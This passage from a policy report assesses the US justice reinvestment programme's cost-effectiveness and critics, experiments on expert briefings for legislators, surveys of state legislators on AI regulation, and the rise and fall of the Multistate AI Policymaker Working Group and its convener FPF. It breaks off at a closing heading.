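- About half the grant had gone to national work such as research, publications and meetings. Open Philanthropy had assumed this was as cost-effective as helping states, and now thought it was less so.
- The other half, $1.5 million, had added to Pew's work in Alabama, Alaska, Maryland, Nebraska and Utah, where Pew would have worked anyway. Pew and Open Philanthropy both guessed that the money increased the impact there by about 10 percent. Five states at 10 percent each is equal to half a state's reform, which implies $3 million for a whole one. The 2014 estimate had been $925,000, so the cost was 3.2 times higher.
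- These states had an average of 13,000 prisoners, compared with 29,000 in the original 27. Each reform therefore affected 2.2 times fewer people.
- Pew expected the new laws to cut prison populations by 16 percent, not 11 percent, which made each reform 1.45 times more effective.

Together these changes cut the cost-effectiveness of an extra dollar for state assistance by a factor of about five (3.24 × 2.23 ÷ 1.45 ≈ 5). The cost per prison year averted would be about $145. This estimate still assumes the effects last ten years, but Alaska repealed most of its law after three.

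The $29 was an average over the whole programme, while the $145 was the return on extra money for a team that was already well funded. A funder starting a new kind of assistance, with no other funders, would get a return closer to the average. It would also risk getting no results from the first few states.

Open Philanthropy ended the grant mainly because Chloe Cockburn, the specialist it had hired to lead its criminal justice work, believed other grants would do more, rather than because of the revised estimate. It still thought Pew's help to states had "produced impressive results", but it wanted to change the wider political landscape over the long term and did not think Pew's national work was the best way to do that.

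Pew objected that the calculation left out other states where it and its partners had worked during the grant. Including them would have improved the estimate, though Open Philanthropy did not say by how much. Pew also argued that the coalitions it funded were already changing the landscape.

### The criticism from the left

Austin, Cadora and their colleagues made two main complaints in 2013. The first was that the programme had abandoned the poor neighbourhoods it was meant to help. They were plainly right about the money, since Sabol and Baumann found that none of the participating states had invested in rebuilding neighbourhoods or in prevention programmes outside the justice system.

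The providers replied by pointing to the lack of research on rebuilding neighbourhoods. They also said that state prison and probation systems had real faults, which they knew how to fix. NCJA's *Justice Reinvestment with a Community Based Focus* reported that the Urban Institute later argued for paying community organisations to prevent crime and provide treatment.

The other complaint was that the programme had settled for small cuts. Austin and colleagues wanted states to turn some felonies into misdemeanours, shorten many sentences and abolish most mandatory minimums and life terms. The programme instead told states to reserve prison for people who had committed serious or violent crimes. More than half of state prisoners are in that group, and their number grew by 95,000 between 2000 and 2016, so a programme that excludes them cannot shrink prisons very much. The legal scholar Michael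 O'Hear also found that states often shortened sentences for some crimes while lengthening them for others.

The best answer to this is that the two parties would not have agreed on shorter sentences for violent crime, and a provider that insisted on them would have had few invitations. Louisiana did include some people convicted of violent crimes, but a later state government made them serve longer again. Still, the falls in prison populations in New York and New Jersey suggest that bigger reductions were possible, at least in some states. The programme kept to what both parties could accept, so it reached many states but changed each of them only a little.

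### The criticism from the right

The Criminal Justice Legal Foundation, a California legal group that favours tougher punishment, attacked the programme from the other side. In its *Study* (2025), the Foundation put federal spending since the programme began at about $380 million and said there was little evidence that public safety had improved. Its researcher, Elizabeth Berger, argued that states celebrated having fewer prisoners without tracking crime or rehabilitation, and that results were mixed in the states that did measure reoffending. She also thought many states had adopted supposedly evidence-based programmes without evaluating them properly. The Foundation proposed either making states account for results or ending the grants.

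The $380 million is much higher than the $132 million Pew reported, mainly because it runs to 2025 and covers everything Congress provided. Sabol and Baumann had already counted more than $160 million by 2017.

The evidence largely supports the Foundation's view, and Sabol and Baumann had reached much the same view six years earlier. They complained that BJA had enrolled 28 states in roughly as many untested packages of reform, when it could have first shown that a few models worked. Evidence that crime fell is lacking, but the Foundation also found no sign that the programme as a whole had made people less safe, and the studies from Kentucky and Missouri suggest the opposite. BJA could have avoided the failure to measure results by making better tracking a condition of receiving the federal money.

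### Federal funding in 2025 and 2026

The programme now also helps states with problems other than sentencing laws. CSG Justice Center's *Justice Reinvestment Programs* (2026) describes recent projects on domestic violence in Kentucky and on people with mental illness who are repeatedly jailed in New Hampshire. Federal money also pays for analysts who work inside state prison departments. Four analysts did this in 2023, and six served seven departments in 2025. In West Virginia and Wyoming they built tools for tracking staffing and risk assessments, and in Wisconsin one is linking health and treatment records to find out which programmes work. This help is cheaper and less political than a working group, and it leaves the state with better data of its own.

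The White House proposed ending the programme's funding in its budget request of May 2025. Kent Scheidegger, legal director of the Criminal Justice Legal Foundation, called the proposal "better than the status quo". Members of both parties had asked Congress to keep the money. The spending law that took effect on 23 January 2026 cut the programme from $32 million to $19 million (Solomon and Pearl, 2026, *DOJ Budget in Focus*). The cut was about 40 percent, in a year when Congress reduced the Justice Department's competitive and formula grants by only 1 percent overall. So the programme had enough support in both parties to survive, but was not protected as well as most other grants.

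Money that Congress approves may also arrive late. By April 2026, six months after the end of the 2025 budget year, the department's main grant office had awarded less than half of that year's funds.

That same month the White House again asked Congress to end the programme, this time for the 2027 budget year. But it requested $41.9 billion for the Justice Department as a whole, 13 percent more than the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*.

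## Experiments and surveys on giving legislators expert help

A state's history cannot show what its legislature would have done without outside help. Some researchers have studied a smaller version of this question by offering expert help to randomly chosen legislators. Their experiments test an assumption behind justice reinvestment assistance, that legislators will use good analysis if someone brings it to them. The experiments did not involve justice reinvestment itself, and they measured what legislators did over weeks or months, not whether the resulting laws worked.

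### Researchers for congressional offices

The Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a programme that connects legislators with academics, works somewhat like justice reinvestment assistance. Its staff ask an office what it is working on and needs to know. They then bring together researchers on that subject, train them in how legislatures work and set up meetings. The researchers might write a briefing paper, testify or comment on the wording of a bill. An early pilot with ten congressional offices dealt with criminal justice. According to *Bridging Public Health Research and State-Level Policy*, the most common requests were for reviews of prevention strategies (37 percent) and summaries of the evidence on causes (23 percent).

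In *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested the programme on child and family policy in 96 congressional offices in 2019. They randomly assigned each office to get either the programme or publicly available research materials. Over the next six months the offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, 108 of which mentioned research. The share of offices introducing at least one bill that mentioned research was 23 percent higher among those that got the programme. These offices were no more likely than the others to introduce a bill on children and families, so the help seems to have changed the content of their bills rather than the number.

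The measure was loose. Coders counted a bill whether it cited an existing study or called for a new one, so an office could qualify by ordering a report. Nobody judged whether the research supported the bill or improved it.

Crowley and colleagues also surveyed the offices' staff. Those in the programme valued research 7 percent more highly for understanding an issue, but there was no clear difference in how much they valued it for making specific decisions or defending a position they already held. The one positive result only just passed the usual statistical threshold. Even if the programme had no effect, three independent tests would produce at least one such result about 14 percent of the time. The questions were about research in general, so the answers don't show whether staff came to trust the people who had helped them.

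The second part of the trial involved 226 researchers. Contact with policymakers fell during the study among researchers who received only standard training, but did not fall significantly among those in the programme. An organisation that arranges the meetings may therefore be useful partly because it keeps experts from losing contact with policymakers.

Crowley and colleagues tested a programme they ran themselves, though random assignment and public bill records limit how much this could have affected the main result. They concluded that some policymakers in both parties will use research. However, their published results combine all the offices, and about 59 percent of the legislators were Democrats.

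### Briefings on veterans' bills

The political scientist Adam Zelizer ran a more tightly controlled experiment in 2015, when he was a doctoral student working for the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group of legislators in a southern state. The legislature had few staff and no committee for veterans' affairs, so members had little other help on the subject. He met 76 legislators, almost all in person, and briefed each on four bills drawn at random from a set of 16. A one-page report set out the current law, the problem, the proposed change and its cost. Members heard that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

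Members cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills they heard about in a briefing and 8.1 percent of the others. The difference is large relative to the starting rate, but it still took about 20 briefings to gain one cosponsor, as Zelizer explained in the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*. Zelizer also combined this experiment with a second one in 2016 and estimated that the effect on colleagues who had not been briefed was about 60 percent as large as the direct effect, according to the same interview. A working group might spread information in the same way, since its members go back to colleagues who never met the analysts.

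Briefings could also reduce support. One of the 16 bills had a serious drafting error, and members who heard about it in a briefing were about 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill. This suggests that they took in the content and were not just responding to the attention. But the result comes from a single bill, which Zelizer chose to analyze afterwards. The sponsor also appears to have corrected the error before the vote, so some members may have acted on outdated information. Experts who advise on a bill need to update their advice as the bill changes.

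Almost all the effect came from members who already tended to support the sponsor's other bills. On a more divisive subject, the same briefing might make supporters more active without affecting anyone else, which would widen the gap between the two groups.

Cosponsoring is public and members do it selectively, so it is a better measure than a survey response. It still doesn't show that a member trusted the briefing or that the bill was good. Helping veterans is popular, and no registered lobbyist represented veterans in that legislature. AI companies, by contrast, can afford to send people to dispute whatever an outside expert says.

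### The same information from an advocate

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2023) reports a 2016 experiment in the same legislature that tested whether it matters who briefs legislators. The researchers randomly assigned 81 members to a briefing from a caucus staffer, a briefing from a citizen advocate, or no briefing. The advocate was a disabled veteran who had once interned there and knew many of the members. Both messengers gave the same information about 16 veterans' bills.

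In the raw figures, members supported 26.7 percent of the bills the staffer had briefed them on, 13.5 percent of those the advocate had briefed them on, and 16.3 percent of the rest. But by chance, the staffer's briefings had more often covered two bills that were popular anyway. After adjusting for this, Camp and colleagues estimated the staffer's effect at +4.0 percentage points (standard error 3.1) and the advocate's at −1.2 points (standard error 2.1). Neither effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the difference between them may also be due to chance.

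Camp and colleagues concluded that nonpartisan staff may be more credible than outside advocates. The estimate for the staffer is close to Zelizer's 2015 result, which gives some support to the part of the claim about staff. The comparison with the advocate is much weaker because it is based on briefings for about 50 members.

The other three experiments each covered about 200 legislators in a northern state with a large, professional legislature. In the first two, a college's lobbyist asked all of them to tweet support for student aid and building grants, but sent each legislator research on only one of those topics. The research made no detectable difference. In the last, the head of a college association emailed about half the legislators about student aid, and no legislator in either group posted a message. These are poor tests of expert help, because an email asking for a tweet is very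 different from months of work with a committee.

Justice reinvestment providers fall somewhere between the staffer and the advocate, because they came from outside the legislature but at its request, and worked alongside its staff. If the source of expertise does matter, working closely with the legislature helps a provider, but having a funder that also pays a lobbyist, as Pew did in Alaska, hurts it.

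Legislators often say they want independent help. In interviews for *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators to Non-Partisan Research*, every participant favoured creating or expanding independent research agencies, and one wished that academics would get in touch more often. A 2021 national survey, which its author describes in *Unmet Desire* (Issues in Science and Technology), found that local policymakers wanted more contact with researchers than they had. But legislators do not want every kind of information. In a field experiment reported in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, Kalla (2018) found that most state legislators did not care to learn what the public thought.

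### Expert help as a subsidy

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) offered an explanation for which legislators use outside help. It argued that lobbyists give free labour to legislators who already agree with them. Legislators have too few staff to work on every subject they care about, and outside experts supply research, drafting and political intelligence that let them do more of what they already wanted to do. Earlier theories treated lobbying as a way of buying votes or changing minds, but lobbyists spend most of their time with allies, which would make little sense if they were trying to persuade.

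In the simplest version, the legislator divides any extra time in the same proportions as before:

extra work on an issue = share of effort the legislator already gives it × amount of help

Suppose an office spends 20 of its 100 staff hours on AI, and an outside expert does 10 hours of its AI work. The office now has the equivalent of 110 hours. It puts 22 of them, still 20%, into AI and uses the other 8 hours it gained for other work. With the same help, an office that already spent 60 hours on AI would go up to 66, a gain three times as large.

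Someone in the office also has to meet the experts, check the draft and win over colleagues. Hall and Deardorff therefore compared the help to a matching grant, which is worth more to legislators who put in more of their own time. The help lets an office get more done in each hour it spends on the issue, and it can draw staff away from other subjects.

The theory predicts that help will go mostly to strong allies and to those with power over bills, such as committee chairs. It also predicts that offering help on an issue to uncommitted legislators and opponents will not make them work harder on it. Only one party, or neither, may therefore take up an offer open to both.

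However, an ally in this theory is anyone who shares the aim, whatever their party. Whitmire and Madden both wanted to avoid building prisons in Texas, and each had asked for help before the analysts arrived. On this account, justice reinvestment worked across party lines because members of both parties had their own reasons for wanting the same policy, and the technical assistance gave them the means to pursue it. The theory would also explain what happened in Louisiana, where the 2017 work helped one group of legislators but did not persuade the people who later replaced them.

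Hall and Deardorff wrote about lobbyists, who tailor their material to one side, but both supporters and opponents of a bill can use neutral analysis. A fiscal estimate written for a committee, for example, may persuade some members that a bill costs too much. An AI assistance programme open to both parties would sometimes help legislators defeat bills its funders wanted.

The evidence only partly fits the theory. As predicted, Zelizer's briefings had the most effect on members who were already sympathetic. But the theory also predicts that allies who get help will do more, and the congressional offices that Crowley and colleagues assisted did not become more likely to introduce bills on children and families.

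Another of Zelizer's experiments suggests that group discussion can reduce members' reluctance to support the other party's bills in a way that private briefings cannot. The legislature's Bipartisan Freshman Caucus, a group of first-term members, discussed randomly selected bills at its meetings. Discussion increased support for those bills, most of all among members of the party opposite the sponsor's. Members were normally less willing to support a bill from the other party, even when its sponsor's general views were close to their own, but discussion almost eliminated this difference.

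This is the best experimental support for the working group as a method, since it suggests that members learn things about a bill from colleagues in the other party that they would not otherwise believe or notice. Again, the parties broadly agreed on the topics. It isn't known whether discussion would help a bill as much if party leaders or large companies were fighting it.

### Whether officials accept unwelcome evidence

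In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) tested persuasion more directly by presenting established expert findings on three policy debates to state and local policymakers in a national survey. Some findings were more comfortable for Republicans and others for Democrats, but officials moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence in either case. In *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024) reran the analysis with Lee's data and code and got nearly identical results. This shows that the calculations were sound, but a new sample of officials might still respond differently.

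*Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, published by Good Authority, describes a similar finding by Daniel Bergan and colleagues among 232 elected local officials. Each official saw strong or weak evidence on two of four policies, which included rent control and "stand-your-ground" self-defence laws. Strong evidence, from several large studies, raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale. Weak evidence, such as a news story about one small programme, hardly changed it. Partisanship still had some effect, as conservatives were less convinced than liberals by strong evidence for cash assistance.

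These results are encouraging for anyone who hopes to brief both parties, but officials answering a survey face no pressure from party leaders or lobbyists and don't have to vote. The quality of the evidence could also be a problem for briefings on AI. Researchers can do several large studies of rent control because cities have tried it for decades, whereas much of the concern about frontier AI is about events that have not happened.

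Officials may accept evidence in a survey and still disagree about the facts in office. *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized* (Lee, Nyhan and colleagues, 2021) reports matching surveys of officials and the public. The officials were better informed, but the gap between the parties was no smaller among them than among the public. One possible reason is that the two parties see different evidence.

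In a 2025 study in *Science*, Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang found partisan differences in how policymakers use science. In congressional committees, Democrats cited science at almost double the Republican rate. Among think tanks the difference was fivefold, according to Ruiz-Branch's *Policy decisions affected by party affiliation, views about science*. The parties also differed in the content and character of the science they cited, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Northwestern Study Finds Science Used Differently by Policymakers in Different Parties* (2025).

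A follow-up looked for science that both parties cite, using about 425,000 citations to nearly 200,000 scientific papers. Kellogg Insight's *Divided in Politics, United in Science* reports that only 6.7 percent of the papers had been cited by both parties. That figure somewhat overstates the divide, because the average paper received only about two citations, and a paper with a single citation can't have been cited by both. Still, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026) found that the few shared papers mattered more than their number suggests.

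Papers cited by both parties were more common in economics and rarer on race, gender and climate, according to Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds bipartisan-cited science is rarely used by policymakers*. Furnas gave the example of tax policy, where the parties want different things but cite some of the same economists. Prison costs and bed forecasts are similar evidence, which may have made it easier for the parties to share evidence on justice reinvestment than on most subjects.

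Citation counts can't show why the parties differ. Republicans might distrust scientists, work on subjects with less research, or rely on other kinds of evidence. A committee can also cite a paper to support a decision it has already made, even if none of its members have read the paper.

### What state legislators thought about AI

State legislators have been surveyed about AI, but the evidence is old for such a fast-moving subject. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT was released. They received replies from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2 percent. None came from California or Texas. About two-thirds of respondents were Republicans, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators.

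Sixty-five percent of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Forty-five percent would support requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, with no clear party gap. The parties differed more on what form regulation should take and on some uses of AI.

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
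| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Prefer formal government regulation to softer oversight | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in police use | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous vehicles | 28% | 31% |

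The large differences are probably real, but the apparent agreement is less certain. With only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, the survey could easily miss a party gap of 15 points. Legislators who answer an email about AI may also be more interested in the subject than their colleagues.

Jacobson and colleagues asked legislators to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did, and ranked academics a little lower on AI policy in general. The difference over academics disappeared on narrower questions, where both parties ranked them second on average for ethical and social issues and third for security and economic competition. A legislator who is wary of professors in general may still want one to answer a particular question, and technical assistance is meant to provide such answers.

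Republicans were also about 31 points less likely to support building up the government's own capacity and expertise in AI. They might prefer temporary outside help to a new agency, or they might see such help as a step towards one, but the survey had no question about this. It recorded whom legislators said they would listen to, but it did not test a briefing, so it does not show whether listening would change anything. Its questions were about AI in general and particular uses of it, and have little bearing on the risks of the most capable models.

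### How AI bills became partisan

Jacobson and colleagues also followed AI bills that became law in three states between 2019 and 2022. They identified four things that can turn a new issue into a partisan fight: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part, and which existing policy area the issue becomes attached to.

In 2019, Idaho legislators debated the risk scores that courts use in deciding whom to release before trial. Representative Greg Chaney, a Republican, proposed requiring proof that the scores were free of bias. When colleagues disputed that racial bias was a problem, Chaney and other supporters argued instead that nobody could see how the scores worked. The legislature removed the bias requirement and unanimously passed a law opening the scoring tools to public inspection.

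Idaho's main outside expert was Jeffrey Clayton of the American Bail Coalition, who had attacked Alaska's reform a year earlier. He helped draft and amend the bill. Both parties accepted his help even though the bail industry had a financial reason to want limits on risk scores, so their agreement does not prove that his advice was neutral.

In Illinois, the choice of policy tool affected bipartisan support. With support from both parties, the legislature passed a bill in 2019 that required employers to tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. Some Republicans saw even this reporting duty as a burden on small firms.

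Two Colorado bills differed in their support across parties, seemingly in part because of who testified. A 2021 bill on insurers' use of AI set 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups against ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. In 2022, six academics testified on a bill restricting facial recognition by police and schools, and some Republicans supported it.

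The academics' testimony may not explain the result, because much else had changed. The second bill mainly restricted government rather than business, and only two witnesses opposed it. All six academics also favoured the restrictions, so legislators were not hearing a balanced panel. Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that passed, so they could not tell whether other bills had failed despite expert testimony.

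Jacobson and colleagues warned that early agreement on AI may be a "pseudo-consensus". A Democrat might vote for a disclosure rule as a first step towards stronger regulation, while a Republican votes for the same rule to prevent it. They thought the opportunity for cooperation had narrowed since 2022, as companies' lobbying became more organised and legislators turned to stronger measures. Supporters of justice reinvestment also had different aims, but they wanted the same next step.

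## The multistate AI working group and the loss of its neutral convener

The closest AI counterpart to justice reinvestment assistance so far is the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group. James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, started it in 2023, and it grew to more than 200 state lawmakers from over 45 states. A nonprofit, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), ran its meetings as a neutral convener. FPF withdrew in February 2025, after free-market critics accused it of spreading European-style regulation. The group worked mainly on discrimination by AI systems in areas such as hiring and lending, not on the dangers of frontier AI, so its history is better evidence about this kind of assistance than about policy on those dangers.

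### How the group began

While helping write Connecticut's 2022 data privacy law, Maroney compared notes with Robert Rodriguez, a Democratic senator writing a similar law in Colorado. *What's next for US state-level AI legislation* (2023), published by IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists, quotes Maroney complaining that legislators get stuck in their own state's "silo". He wanted them to share what they knew about AI and how they had got bills passed. According to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*, technology companies had told lawmakers "loud and clear" that they disliked having different rules in every state, so he hoped states would at least agree on definitions.

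The legislators planned from the start to develop common bill text. In August 2023 Maroney was preparing to work on model legislation with lawmakers in Colorado, New York, Virginia, Minnesota and elsewhere, according to Akin Gump's *Connecticut Senator Discusses Upcoming AI Legislation* (2023). That month the legislators announced their effort at a national summit in Indianapolis. Axios' *State lawmakers want tougher regulation of AI technology* (2023) described the effort's purpose as developing legislation with "unified language".

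The first meeting, on 14 September 2023, gave members an overview of AI and its uses. More than 60 legislators from nearly 30 states were taking part, and they planned to meet online every other week, according to Pluribus News' *AI spurs huddle of lawmakers from more than half of states* (2023). Many had no background in technology, and Maroney said the few who did, including one who had worked at Microsoft, helped the others through the harder questions.

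### What FPF supplied

FPF is a Washington think tank that brings companies, academics and consumer advocates together to discuss technology policy. More than 90 percent of its funding comes from the private sector. In *2025 May be the Year of AI Legislation*, its chief executive, Polonetsky (2025), wrote that several state lawmakers had asked FPF in 2023 to act as an independent facilitator, and that FPF neither drafted bills nor pressed lawmakers to adopt any approach.

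A steering committee of members chose the topics and speakers. FPF handled administration and helped find experts from industry, universities, civil society and government. Maroney chaired the committee, which had seven Democratic and three Republican legislators and an official from California's privacy agency. The Republicans were Fiona McFarland of Florida, Giovanni Capriglione of Texas and Shelley Hughes of Alaska, the senator who had supported and then opposed her state's 2016 criminal justice reform.

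The group alternated between open sessions with outside experts and closed sessions for lawmakers and their staff. All sessions followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, a Q&A page from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), explains that the staff who ran the sessions could not share details even with their own colleagues. FPF's member companies had no contact with the group unless the steering committee invited one of their experts to speak.

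The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) was more involved in state legislation than this description suggests. In a 2024 report on state AI bills, it wrote that it had "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals". Tatiana Rice, the staff member who handled experts' requests to address the group, had also sent Connecticut's legislature comments on Maroney's bill. Neither fact shows that FPF wrote anybody's legislation, but it was separately commenting on bills introduced by members of the group whose neutral meetings it ran.

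### The bills in four states

Maroney's bill came first. He created it with the group's help, according to Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Lawmaker Gains Prominence as States Grapple With AI* (2024). The bill failed in 2024 but became the model for the law that Colorado passed that May.

The bills in this family applied when AI was a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision", such as whether someone gets a job, a loan or a home. Developers had to tell their customers about a system's risks. The business using the system had to write a risk management plan and assess whether the system might discriminate.

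| Bill | Connection with the group | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut SB 2 | Maroney's own bill | Failed in 2024 under threat of a veto from a Democratic governor, and again in 2025 |
| Colorado SB 205 | Modelled on Maroney's 2024 bill | Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed it in May 2024 with reservations |
| Virginia HB 2094 | Same general framework | Passed the Senate 21 to 19; a Republican governor vetoed it in March 2025 |
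| Texas HB 1709 | Capriglione borrowed from the framework | He replaced it with a much narrower bill in March 2025 |

In December 2024, 62 lawmakers from 32 states signed an open letter, which the IAPP published, calling for state AI laws. They promised draft model bills by early January and added that a model written by some members did not have the endorsement of the rest. FPF likewise said that the group did not aim to advance specific proposals, though its members might. This distinction between the group and its members was formally correct, but it was hard for an outsider to believe when the group's chairman was circulating a model bill and had been planning one since before the first meeting.

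The group gave companies plenty of opportunity to object. On 27 January 2025 it held a hearing on the draft model, Maroney's new Connecticut version and the Texas bill. Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Privacy & AI Update #2* (2025) reports that the great majority of the invited witnesses came from industry and proposed ways to weaken the bills. Its writer testified for the other side, as did other consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the union federation. Abbate (2025), who spoke for a software trade association in *Testimony of Bethany Abbate*, praised the group's approach as "thoughtful" but asked it to limit "algorithmic discrimination" to measurable harm and to drop the rules on labelling AI-generated content.

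### The case against FPF's neutrality

In his first week back in office, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI and replaced it with one about removing barriers to American leadership. On 24 January, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked Polonetsky on social media what part FPF had played in promoting the state bills. Polonetsky replied that FPF was a "neutral facilitator", according to a press report reproduced in the R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants*.

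The fullest criticism came in February from Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. In *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, an article in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball pointed out that nearly every legislator on the steering committee had introduced a bill on algorithmic discrimination. The bills worked in similar ways and often used identical wording. FPF's staff had written broadly supportive articles about them, and legislators had publicly thanked the staff. Ball concluded that FPF was probably not an entirely neutral facilitator, but conceded that nobody could say who had led the work.

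The identical wording is weak evidence against FPF, because legislators had formed the group partly to share wording. They could have copied from Maroney or Colorado without FPF's help. The supportive articles are stronger evidence, since FPF staff wrote them.

Ball also argued that the bills imported Europe's AI Act, and showed that Virginia's list of exempt systems matched the European list almost word for word. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, later examined this claim in *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed* (2025). It found borrowed definitions and exemptions, and rules on labelling AI content that the drafters seemed to have copied. But the differences were much larger than the similarities. The European law sets technical requirements for each AI product, while Virginia's bill regulated only organisations and let them meet most of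 its requirements by following industry standards. The definition of AI that the two texts share comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members approved the original version in 2019, during Trump's first term. The exemptions Ball quoted also narrowed the Virginia bill's scope.

Joe Lonsdale, a technology investor who co-founded the data company Palantir, alleged in Fox News (2025) that the federal government had committed nearly $5 million to FPF under Biden and that the organisation was busy drafting state bills. His evidence for the drafting was that sponsors with ties to FPF had introduced similar bills in several states. Ball had been more cautious about making the same inference from shared text.

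### Withdrawal, a new Texas bill and a veto

FPF left on 25 February 2025, a month after Thierer's question. In a statement that the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) added to its original announcement of the working group, Polonetsky wrote that government grants had never paid for the multistate work or for anything else FPF did on state legislation. He denied any role in the Texas bill, which Capriglione had worked on with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative organization. Polonetsky still thought the two parties could find common ground on AI. He said he was withdrawing FPF because he did not want "misperceptions" about the working group to damage its wider work.

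Polonetsky's defence was partly political. He agreed with Vice President JD Vance that European regulation would not work in the United States, and praised American companies for "winning against China". An organisation that wanted Republicans' trust had reason to write this, but a neutral convener would not normally take a side on the main question its members were debating.

Capriglione filed his new bill, HB 149, on 14 March. He had earlier said he wanted to create "a red state model", and free-market groups had attacked the first version as a blue-state one. MultiState's *Texas AI Bill 2.0* (2025) compares the two texts:

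- The duties on private companies that build or use "high-risk" AI disappeared, along with the impact assessments.
- The new bill banned AI made with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Unequal results alone would not prove intent.
- The duty to tell people they were dealing with AI, and the ban on scoring citizens' behaviour, now covered only government.
- A new state AI council lost its power to make rules.
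- A new clause prohibited AI that discriminates against political viewpoints.

Thierer called the rewrite a "sensible course correction", although he disliked the clause on political viewpoints (Pluribus News' *Capriglione introduces overhauled AI bill in Texas*). The House passed a revised version 146 to 3 (TCAI's *Revised version of Texas TRAIGA passes House, heads to Senate*, 2025). Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Capriglione told the IAPP that Texas had aimed to protect people from the biggest harms without being "overburdensome" (IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*). Like Colorado's 2022 facial recognition law, the Texas law won support from both parties after its sponsors aimed it mainly at government.

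Ten days after Capriglione filed his redraft, Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia vetoed HB 2094. According to the R Street Institute, he argued that the bill would reduce jobs and investment in the state and would burden small firms without compliance departments the most. Some consumer advocates did not regret the veto. *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025), from the privacy group EPIC, argued that the bill had too many exemptions to protect anyone.

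The timing doesn't support blaming FPF's departure for both defeats. Virginia's Senate had split 21 to 19 six days before FPF left, and businesses had been attacking the first Texas bill for months. A new administration hostile to regulation and an industry that disliked the compliance costs probably caused both the controversy over the convener and the opposition to the bills.

### Senator Cruz's letter

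On 7 April Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the US Senate's commerce committee, wrote to Polonetsky demanding documents (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). Cruz relied on four kinds of evidence in the letter.

Cruz first asked how far federal grants had influenced FPF's work in the states. In February 2024, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy had awarded FPF money that he linked to helping agencies "support the equitable use of AI". He offered no evidence that the grants had influenced FPF's state work, and Polonetsky had already denied it.

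Cruz also listed FPF's policy positions. FPF had sent comments on AI to six federal bodies, joined a consortium attached to the government's AI Safety Institute, and supported state laws against AI bias. Cruz wrote that FPF calling itself a mediator "doesn't mean it lacks a point of view". That was fair, though many of the filings covered technical matters such as detecting AI phone calls, and commenting on a federal rule is different from steering a state legislator.

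The evidence about a press release was more damaging. FPF announced the grants in 2024 under a headline about advancing Biden's executive order. After Trump told agencies to end grants related to "equity", FPF changed the headline to one about privacy technologies and removed the references to equity. Cruz cited the current page and an archived copy of the old one. Polonetsky's February statement described the grants as support for data-sharing and privacy technologies without mentioning the edit. FPF may only have been trying to protect its funding, but quietly rewriting its own record gives both parties a reason to doubt it as a convener.

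Finally, Cruz complained that FPF had refused to name the group's members beyond the steering committee. The signatures on the December letter bring the number of publicly identified participants to 64, which leaves about two-thirds of the 200 or more unidentified.

Cruz's press release, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, went further than his letter by calling FPF "a key player" in creating the Texas bill, which Polonetsky had denied. Capriglione sat on the steering committee, worked closely with Maroney's group and borrowed many features of the Texas bill from Maroney's. The public record therefore links the Texas bill to the group's legislators, but it doesn't establish that FPF's staff contributed to it.

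Cruz gave FPF until 21 April to provide, among other things, the names of its registered lobbyists, every web page it had changed since the November 2024 election, and a list of all its meetings on AI since January 2024 with the names of attendees. Complying in full would have exposed legislators who had joined the working group on the understanding that their discussions were private.

Maroney defended FPF, telling Privacy Daily that it had been "purely providing administrative support" and that it was a shame people could attack a bipartisan effort to bring in experts (*Conn. Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI, Privacy Bills*). He said the group was "on pause" until a new organisation could take over. FPF does not appear to have published a reply to Cruz, and the committee does not appear to have announced any findings. The letter may still have discouraged other nonprofits from replacing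 FPF, since they could now expect similar demands.

### What came next

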